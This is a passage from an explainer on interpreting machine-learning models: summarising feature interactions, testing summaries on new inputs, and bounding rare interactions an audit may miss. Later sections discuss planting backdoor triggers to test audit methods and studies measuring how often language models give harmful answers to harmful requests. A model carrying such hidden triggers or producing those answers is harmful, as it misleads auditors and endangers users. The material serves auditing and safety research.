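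A complete set of components also lets you remove unwanted effects and check the result. In a simulation by Hiabu and colleagues, men worked ten hours a week more than women on average and earned an extra 20 units for being men. Each hour added one unit of pay, so the full pay gap was about 30 units, of which about 10 were due to hours. A model trained on sex and hours predicted a median gap of 29.79. Retraining it without sex didn't change this figure, because hours contained almost the same information. Dropping every component that involved sex reduced the gap to 10.57. This works only if sex affects hours and hours don't affect sex, which is plausible here, but in other cases the causal direction is often unknown.

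The drawback is the number of plots. Ten features need 10 curves, 45 surfaces for pairs and 120 sets of surfaces for triples. For the pair-weight model, the complete collection would simply be the model's list of 499,500 weights. Exact calculation is also practical only for models built from low-order parts, such as shallow trees.

### Choosing representative inputs

We can also summarise a model by showing its explanations for a few well-chosen inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced a method for this, the submodular pick, together with LIME in 2016. It takes the LIME explanations of many inputs and a limit on how many a person is willing to read:

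1. Score each feature by the square root of its total absolute weight over all the explanations.
2. Choose the input whose explanation contains the features with the highest combined score.
3. Add the input that contributes the highest combined score from features not yet shown, and repeat until the limit.

A selection problem is "submodular" if an input adds less to the total as the selection grows. For any such problem, choosing one input at a time achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible total.

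The same procedure works for interactions. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, A would score 22.4, B 3.2 and C 31.6. If the one input with B also has A, it contains all three interactions, so the method picks it first. Otherwise, the first input picked contains A and C, and the second contains B. Two inputs are therefore enough to reveal B, which most of the rankings put last.

However, the selected inputs don't show how common each interaction is. They may show C with only one sign, because once C has appeared, selecting a second input where C has the opposite sign has no benefit under the method. A few explanations can also show only a limited number of interactions. Ten texts from the pair-weight model show at most 100 of its 499,500 pairs.

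### Splitting the inputs into regions

If an effect changes with another feature, we can divide the inputs by that feature and average within each part. The idea is old. The survey by Tsang and colleagues traces it to Automatic Interaction Detection, a method from 1959 that found interactions by dividing data into separate groups. REPID applies it to the behaviour of a trained model, one feature at a time:

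1. Draw the curve that shows how each input's output changes with the chosen feature.
2. Subtract each curve's own average, so that only its shape matters. If the feature has no interactions, all the curves now coincide.
3. Try splitting the inputs at each value of every other feature. Choose the split that leaves the curves in each group closest to their group's average.
4. Repeat within each group until further splits help little or the groups become too small.

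The result is a small decision tree with an average curve for each final region. In a simulation, the effect of one feature had a slope of −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two other features. The first split removed 83.5 percent of the differences between curves, and two more splits brought the total to 97.5 percent.

GADGET, a method from Herbinger and colleagues' 2023 study, finds one set of regions for several features at once. It also works with other kinds of curve, such as those based on SHAP values or on accumulated local effects, which are calculated from small changes around real data points. The table shows the results on real data.

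| Method and data | Model | Effects summarised | Regions | Differences between curves removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPID, Titanic passengers | Random forest | Age | at most 8 | 64% |
| GADGET, COMPAS re-arrest risk | Support vector machine | 5 features | 4 | 86% |
| GADGET, bicycle rentals | Random forest | Hour and working day | 2 | 88% |
| GADGET, spam emails | Random forest | 12 of 57 features | 5 | 67% |

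A few regions can therefore replace many individual curves. In the COMPAS data, GADGET split defendants by age and then by number of earlier crimes. The overall curves showed only slight differences in predicted risk by ethnicity and gender because they averaged over all defendants. Within the regions, the differences were largest for people over 32 with more earlier crimes and for younger people with fewer.

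The percentages come from the same inputs that determined the splits, so they may be too high for new inputs. In REPID, an extra split can never lower the percentage on those inputs, even if it separates only noise. GADGET tries to filter out such noise before splitting. It shuffles the outcomes in the training data, retrains the model many times, and keeps only features whose curves differ more in the original model than in 95 percent of the retrained ones.

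This filter can discard useful features. For bicycle rentals, it kept only the hour and the working day. When Herbinger and colleagues put temperature back as a possible split, splitting on it removed a further 15 percent of the differences between the curves for the hour.

The choice of curve also affects the splits. SHAP divides an interaction among its features, so high-order interactions have less influence on the splits. In a simulation with five true regions, GADGET usually found five when it used partial dependence or recalculated the SHAP values after each split. Without recalculation, it usually stopped at two. With a neural network and two features whose correlation was 0.9, GADGET always split on the right feature when it used accumulated local effects. When it used partial dependence, it split on the wrong one in 30 percent of runs, because changing one feature alone created inputs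 unlike the training data.

Herbinger and colleagues say that GADGET works well if interactions are "not overly local". An interaction like B's, on 0.1 percent of emails, could never have a region of its own in the spam test, because a region had to contain at least 100 of the 4,601 emails, or about 2 percent. C is much easier, because one split is enough if a single feature determines its sign. For the pair-weight model, splitting on one word separates only the 0.5 percent of texts that contain it. Four splits would leave 98 percent of texts in one region, where a word's effect still depends on which other words are present.

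Recent work changes what a region should have in common:

- Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, look for regions where different explanation methods agree. They prove that two methods that mask features in the same way can disagree about a feature only because of interactions, so removing interactions within a region also removes the disagreement.
- *Regional Explanations* (2026) groups inputs by which features matter for them, instead of by their feature values. Inputs in the same group can then be far apart, which may make the group harder to describe with a simple rule.
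- *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) learns pairs of regions, one of inputs and one of outputs, and aims for input regions that are both sufficient and necessary for their outputs.

All three still need inputs that fall into reasonably large groups if the summary is to stay short.

### When is a short summary sound?

The activation frequencies largely determine how well a short list can summarise the interactions across many inputs. The next table compares three invented models, each with an average of ten salient interactions per input.

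In the concentrated model, 20 interactions each appear on 45 percent of inputs, and another 1,000 each appear on 0.1 percent. In the gradual model, the most common interaction appears on 83 percent of inputs, the second on half as many, the third on a third as many, and so on through 100,000. In the flat model, 10,000 interactions each appear on 0.1 percent of inputs. The figures give the share of all salient effects that involve an interaction on the list. This share equals dictionary coverage if all active sets are the same size.

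| Most frequent interactions listed | Concentrated | Gradual | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 24% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 90% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 91% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 62% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 81% | 100% |

A list of 20 interactions summarises the first model well, and the next 80 add almost nothing. For the gradual model, the list has no natural cutoff. For the flat model, no short list is useful, and changing the ranking rule can't help if all the effects are similar in size. In that case it is better to look for another kind of short description, such as the product formula for the pair-weight model.

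We don't know the true frequencies of a real model, but we can test a summary on new inputs:

1. Divide the inputs at random into two groups before choosing thresholds, features or regions. Keep related inputs, such as several records of one patient, in the same group.
2. Build summaries of different sizes from the first group.
3. Measure each one on the second group. For a list, this means coverage. For a formula, it means how accurately it predicts the model's output. For regions, it means how close new curves are to their region's average.
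4. Plot the result against the size of the summary.

If the curve rises quickly and levels off near the top, a short summary is sound. If it keeps climbing slowly, the model resembles the gradual example. If the summary does much better on the first group than on the second, it is partly overfitted to the inputs used to build it.

A list can cover the inputs it was built from far better than new ones. For the pair-weight model, a list built from 1,000 texts has full coverage on those texts but only 2 percent on the next one. The coverage figures for faces and motorbikes don't come from new inputs either, so they don't measure coverage on new inputs.

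Coverage is worth measuring by effect size as well as by count, and the worst inputs are worth plotting next to the average. A list that contains only A and C accounts for about 99.9 percent of the total effect on an average input, but 9 to 17 percent on the one input in a thousand where B appears.

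## What do sparse explanations miss on rare inputs?

An explanation of one input leaves out a rare interaction unless that input contains it. A formula fitted to the whole model can also leave it out, because the interaction hardly changes the average error. This is a serious gap for an auditor who wants to know whether a model ever does something unacceptable.

Rarity also depends on who chooses the inputs. An interaction that occurs on one ordinary input in a million can occur on every input from someone who knows what triggers it.

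### How many inputs does it take?

If an interaction has an activation frequency of $p$, the chance that it appears at least once among $N$ random inputs is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

A case that occurs in one of every 10,000 inputs has a 9.5 percent chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 1,000 inputs. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 inputs.

By the same formula, an interaction that doesn't appear in $N$ random inputs could still have a frequency as high as about $3/N$, because $N$ inputs would miss an interaction that common about 5 percent of the time. If it doesn't appear in a thousand inputs, its frequency could still be about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 occurrences a day for a model that processes a million inputs a day.

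Many rare interactions can also, together, affect a substantial share of inputs. Suppose a model has 1,000 interactions that each occur on one input in 10,000, independently of one another. At least one of them then occurs on 9.5 percent of inputs. After testing 1,000 inputs, an auditor has found about 95 of the interactions, and 8.7 percent of new inputs contain at least one that is still undiscovered. Testing 30,000 inputs leaves about 50 undiscovered, and the auditor would have to test about 99,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding them all.

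Looking for interactions also takes much more computation than looking at outputs. With ten features, each input takes 1,024 runs of the model, so 30,000 inputs take about 31 million. An auditor could run the model once on each input and explain only the surprising outputs, but this would miss an interaction that turns a deserved loan approval into an ordinary-looking refusal.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

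The $3/N$ limit applies to one particular interaction. The Good-Turing estimate uses the number of interactions seen exactly once to estimate how often unseen interactions will turn up. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) credits the idea largely to Alan Turing.

For interactions, the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{number of interactions salient on exactly one input}}{\text{total number of detections on all inputs}}.$$

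The share of detections whose interaction appears on only one input estimates what share of the detections on the next input will be new. If a given input had come last, a detection on it would have been new only if the interaction appeared on no other input. The share of one-time detections is therefore the share of all detections that would have been new if their input had come last.

The first 1,000 texts from the pair-weight model yield 10,000 detections, of which about 9,800 are pairs seen only once. The estimate is therefore that 98 percent of the pairs in the next text will be new, which is correct. For the model with ten fixed pairs, the estimate is zero, which is also correct. Neither estimate requires knowing the size of the vocabulary.

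We can estimate the total number of interactions from the number seen once ($f_1$) and the number seen twice ($f_2$). The Chao1 formula from ecology adds about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number found so far. In the pair-weight model, about 98 pairs appear twice, so the formula gives roughly 500,000 pairs after a sample that contained only 9,900. The estimate is this accurate because all the pairs are equally common. If some were much rarer, it would usually be too low.

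Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these formulas to fuzzing, which tests software by generating huge numbers of inputs to look for faults. He treated each path through the tested software as a species. In one week, a fuzzer ran 973 million inputs on an image library and found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths. Estimated coverage reached 97.7 percent after the first day, and the other six days added only two percentage points. Böhme also covers inputs that belong to several species at once, as when each line of code an input runs counts as a species, and an input with several interactions is the same kind of case.

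*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that even when testing has found no faults, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error, since such a test would belong to a new species. But this bound is only an estimate and can be zero by luck. Suppose a model has ten interactions that appear on every input and an eleventh that appears on one in 10,000. A test of 1,000 inputs has about a 90 percent chance of missing the eleventh. If it does, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, while the $3/N$ rule still allows a frequency of up to 0.3 percent.

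Formal guarantees are also too coarse for very rare events. According to a result cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the probability that the true unseen share exceeds its expected value by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-N\varepsilon^2}$. With 30,000 inputs and this bound set to 5 percent, $\varepsilon$ is about one percentage point, a hundred times the frequency of an interaction that occurs on one input in 10,000.

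The estimate also assumes that the sampling method stays the same. Ten minutes into one test, Böhme's extrapolation predicted that the fuzzer would have run 71.7 percent of the code by minute 15. The fuzzer reached 83.3 percent because it had begun to favour inputs similar to earlier discoveries. An auditor who follows up on interesting inputs would have the same problem.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) adapts the idea to tests of AI systems. Its estimate stays valid even if the tester decides when to stop after seeing the results. None of the interaction studies discussed so far reports a Good-Turing estimate, although several count how many inputs each interaction appears on, and the estimate needs no other data. False detections would inflate the estimate, since many of them also occur only once.

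### Two trigger words

Suppose a model adds $c$ points to its score when two trigger words are both present, and neither word has any effect alone. If each word occurs independently in one input in a thousand, both occur in one in a million. An auditor would need about 3 million random inputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing them together at least once.

If an effect is $c$ when two words appear together and zero otherwise, its variance is $c^2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of inputs that contain both words. Over random inputs, $q$ is 0.000001, so the variance is about $0.000001\,c^2$. If we instead start from one input that contains both words and mask each independently with probability one half, both remain in a quarter of the masked versions. The variance is then $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac34\,c^2 = \tfrac{3}{16}c^2$, about 187,500 times as large.

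A local explanation of this input would therefore easily reveal the interaction. With "absent" as the baseline, the output changes by $c$ only when both words remain, so the pair has an AND interaction of size $c$. But explaining an input with only one of the words doesn't reveal the interaction, so a local explanation can explain the rare behaviour only after someone has found an input with both.

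A global formula fitted to random inputs can omit the pair and still fit almost as well. Even if $c$ is ten times the standard deviation of the rest of the output, omitting the pair lowers $R^2$ by only 0.0001. Any method that keeps the terms with the largest variance would probably drop it.

The result depends on the inputs used for the fit. For example, a quarter of FourierShap's random combinations would include both triggers, which would make the pair easy to find, but most of these combinations look nothing like real texts.

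### Why a small average error is no guarantee

Morales (2025), in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, proved a limit on how much SHAP values can change when we drop terms from a model's Fourier expansion. The features can have several values, and some values can be more common than others, but the features must be independent. If $h$ is the model and $h_{\mathcal S}$ is the shortened formula, the change in the SHAP value $\phi_i$ of feature $i$ satisfies

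$$|\phi_i(h;x)-\phi_i(h_{\mathcal S};x)| \;\le\; W_i(x)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(h-h_{\mathcal S})^2\big]}, \qquad W_i(x)=\Big(\sum_k \frac{\Psi_k(x)^2}{d_k^2}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The sum runs over the dropped terms that involve feature $i$. Each $\Psi_k$ is a basis function of the expansion, such as a parity function, and $d_k$ is the number of features it depends on. The square root is the typical error over all inputs, while the multiplier $W_i(x)$ depends on the input $x$.

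The multiplier can be very large on rare inputs. The next table applies the bound to the two-trigger model, using a shortened formula that omits only the pair's term.

| | Input with neither trigger | Input with both triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error over all inputs | $0.001c$ | $0.001c$ |
| Multiplier | 0.0005 | 499.5 |
| Largest possible error in each trigger's SHAP value | $0.0000005c$ | $0.499c$ |

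In this example, the errors are as large as the bound allows. On the input with both triggers, each trigger should get a SHAP value of about $c/2$, but the shortened formula gives it about $0.001c$. The multiplier is so large because the square of every building block averages 1 over all inputs, so a block that is close to zero on nearly all inputs must be very large on the rest.

The same problem affects any formula judged by its average error. If the typical error is $\delta$, the error on a group of inputs with frequency $q$ can be as large as $\delta/\sqrt q$. A formula with an $R^2$ of 0.9999 has a typical error of 1 percent of the output's standard deviation, yet on one input in a million it can be wrong by ten standard deviations.

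Morales tested the Fourier method on 4,795 patients, 229 of whom had had a stroke. He trained a neural network to predict strokes and approximated it with a formula of single features, pairs and triples. He compared the formula's SHAP values with those from KernelSHAP in eight age groups, and the two methods ranked the features similarly. Once the formula was ready, computing SHAP values from it took 1 to 3 milliseconds per group, while KernelSHAP took 8 to 10 minutes.

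This supports the method as a fast way to get averages, but it doesn't test the bound on individual patients. The comparison used the mean absolute SHAP value in each group, and a test set of about 720 patients averages 90 per group. If the formula were wrong by one unit for a single patient, the group's mean would change by only about 0.01. The procedure also chose terms by how strongly they correlated with the network's predictions, which makes rare combinations easy to miss.

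Agreement between the two methods doesn't show that the network learned sensible patterns either. In the three youngest groups, which had no strokes, both methods ranked "ever married" as the most influential feature. Morales attributes this to the unbalanced data and the close link between marriage and age.

### Rare effects behind a low ranking

A global ranking can hide a rare effect even when the explanation of every input is exact. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained boosted trees to predict the risk of death over twenty years, using 79 features of 14,407 people from a US health survey. They calculated exact SHAP values for everyone, then compared a bar chart of each feature's average absolute SHAP value with a plot showing each person as a dot.

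The dots formed long tails for many medical test results. Like interaction B in the earlier comparison of ranking rules, some features had low average importance but a very large effect on the predicted risk for a few people. These rare effects always raised the risk, which Lundberg and colleagues interpret as a sign that there are many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long.

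Plotting every person reveals a rare effect only if someone in the data has it. An effect that occurs in fewer than about one person in 4,800 has more than a 5 percent chance of being absent from the plot. Interactions are also hard to see in these plots. In the survey data, a blood pressure of 180 raised the risk by different amounts at different ages, but the plot shows this only as a vertical spread of dots. Lundberg and colleagues can also calculate interactions between pairs of features separately, but 79 features form 3,081 pairs, and an auditor would have to choose which to examine.

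### Searching instead of sampling

An auditor who has some idea where rare interactions occur can test far fewer inputs. Suppose an interaction affects one patient in 10,000, and all of those patients have a disease that affects 1 percent of patients. The interaction then affects one in 100 patients with the disease, so testing 300 of them gives the same 95 percent chance of finding it as testing 30,000 random patients.

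Choosing the right groups is difficult. Lundberg and colleagues grouped people by their SHAP values instead of their medical data, so that the people in each group had similar risks for similar reasons. Small groups of this kind would be natural places to test more inputs. But grouping can't reveal an interaction that doesn't occur for anyone in the sample.

Auditors can also construct inputs that rarely or never occur naturally. The table shows how much this could help with the two trigger words if they are among 1,000 candidates.

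| How the auditor chooses inputs | Inputs for a 95% chance of including both triggers |
|---|---|
| At random | about 3 million |
| At random from those that contain one of the triggers | about 3,000 |
| 100 words drawn at random from the 1,000 candidates | about 300 |
| Both triggers inserted on purpose | 1 |

The third method works well because a text with 100 different words contains 4,950 pairs, about 1 percent of all possible pairs. If one of these texts gets an unusual score, masking its words will identify the pair. But the method assumes that the model still responds to the triggers in a jumble of unrelated words, and that the jumble doesn't cause unusual scores for other reasons.

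Automated searches usually improve an input step by step, changing whichever word seems to raise the score most. This can fail for a pure interaction, where two triggers affect the score only when both are present. If both are absent, adding either one leaves the score unchanged, so the score can't guide the search toward the pair. The search would work much better if each trigger had a small effect of its own.

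*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out two more limitations of searching. A search may find examples that are too rare ever to come up in practice, and it may miss real problems if it covers the wrong kind of input or stops too early. A failed search therefore doesn't give an upper limit on how often a problem occurs, whereas $N$ random inputs without a problem do.

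### Faults with a known answer

We can test an audit method by planting a fault and checking whether the method finds it. Lundberg and colleagues did this with a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take from 2,185 features. Their dataset had 147,000 procedures. They trained the model on the first year of data and simulated its use over the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13.

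The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but when SHAP was used to divide the error among the features, the plot for room 6 clearly showed when the swap began. The same method found a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary problem with the hospital's records that affected the general anaesthesia feature.

This is good evidence that averages can hide a local fault, but the test wasn't blind because the researchers knew to look at room 6. An auditor without that knowledge might have to check 2,185 plots and would probably see some false alarms. The method also needs the true outcomes, which for some predictions arrive years later or never.

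To test whether a method finds rare interactions, the natural fault to plant is a backdoor, a behaviour deliberately trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a combination of features, the backdoor is a rare interaction, and the people who planted it know which features are involved. One team could prepare a set of models, some with backdoors and some without, and another team could audit them without knowing which are which. Without the clean models, a method that reports a backdoor in every model would always be right.

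The planted triggers should vary in frequency, in the number of features they combine, and in the size of their effect. This would show where a method starts to fail. A method that finds single trigger words may do much worse on pairs of words that have an effect only when they appear together.

Such a test needs quite a few models. If an audit method finds all the backdoors in 20 models, its true success rate could still be as low as 86 percent, by the same reasoning as the $3/N$ rule. The result also applies only to backdoors like the planted ones. Interactions that a model learns by accident may be harder to find because they may have weaker effects or less clear-cut triggers.

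### How often does a rare behaviour occur?

Some recent methods estimate the probability of a rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur naturally. One of these, importance sampling, makes the behaviour more common and then corrects for the change. In the two-trigger example, we could include each trigger in half of the test inputs instead of one in a thousand, so that a quarter of the inputs contain both. We would then weight each of those inputs by $(0.001/0.5)^2 = 0.000004$, which gives $0.25 \times 0.000004 = 0.000001$, the correct frequency. A hundred inputs would give this answer with a typical error of about 17 percent, but only if we know which words to make more common.

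Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested automated versions on small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a model would choose a given token (a word or word fragment) as its next output when the input tokens were random. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs for each of eight input types to measure the true frequencies, then chose target tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

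Two of the methods used importance sampling. One changed the frequency of each input token separately, based on the token's average effect on the target's score. The other built whole inputs step by step, so it could account for combinations of tokens. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to more complex interactions between tokens in larger models.

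Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each set of activations into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes the two parts are independent. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary random sampling. They acknowledge that real concerns usually involve long outputs and realistic inputs, not single output tokens that follow random input tokens.

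In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and found that the importance-sampling methods often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. This is the most dangerous mistake for an auditor, because a zero suggests that the model will never produce the output. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true frequencies, which an auditor wouldn't have.

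Parulekar and Liu's own method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, varies them slightly, and repeats. If a tenth are kept in each round, six rounds give an estimated probability of one in a million. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor mainly worried about missing a disaster might reasonably prefer the recombination method.

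Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour from a few hundred ordinary tests. For each query, they measured the probability that the model's answer would show a particular harmful behaviour. They used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of queries. They assumed that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is typically $10^{-6}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 0.002 for 10,000 queries and 0.017 for 100,000.

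One study tested forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and it was too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given probability were typically wrong by a factor of about six. These forecasts are rough, but a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries was typically wrong by a factor of more than 1,000.

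These forecasts work because the risk rises gradually, so ordinary queries contain some information about the worst ones. Ordinary queries to the two-trigger model give no such warning. Suppose the harmful behaviour has a probability of one in a million on every query without both triggers and is certain on queries with both. A thousand ordinary queries will then all look equally safe, and the forecast for larger sets will stay at one in a million. Jones and colleagues also tested only queries from the same source as the original ones, so their results don't cover users who adapt their queries to the model.

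Other recent work concerns rare answers to the same query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five language models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when sampled 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

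The automated judge may have wrongly labelled some of these answers as harmful. If it did so for one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than this, at least for that model.

Angell and colleagues altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then used importance sampling to correct for the change, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and give more of the sampling budget to partly written answers that seem likely to become harmful. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more general framework but describes the field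 as "still in its infancy".

An auditor can't rule out harmful answers on rare inputs by estimating the risk of one query. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording may reveal little about the risk of another.

A search that finds a harmful input also gives the auditor an example on which masking can show which features interact. A method that only recombines activations may correctly estimate that a behaviour occurs once in a million inputs, but it doesn't provide an input on which to study the cause.
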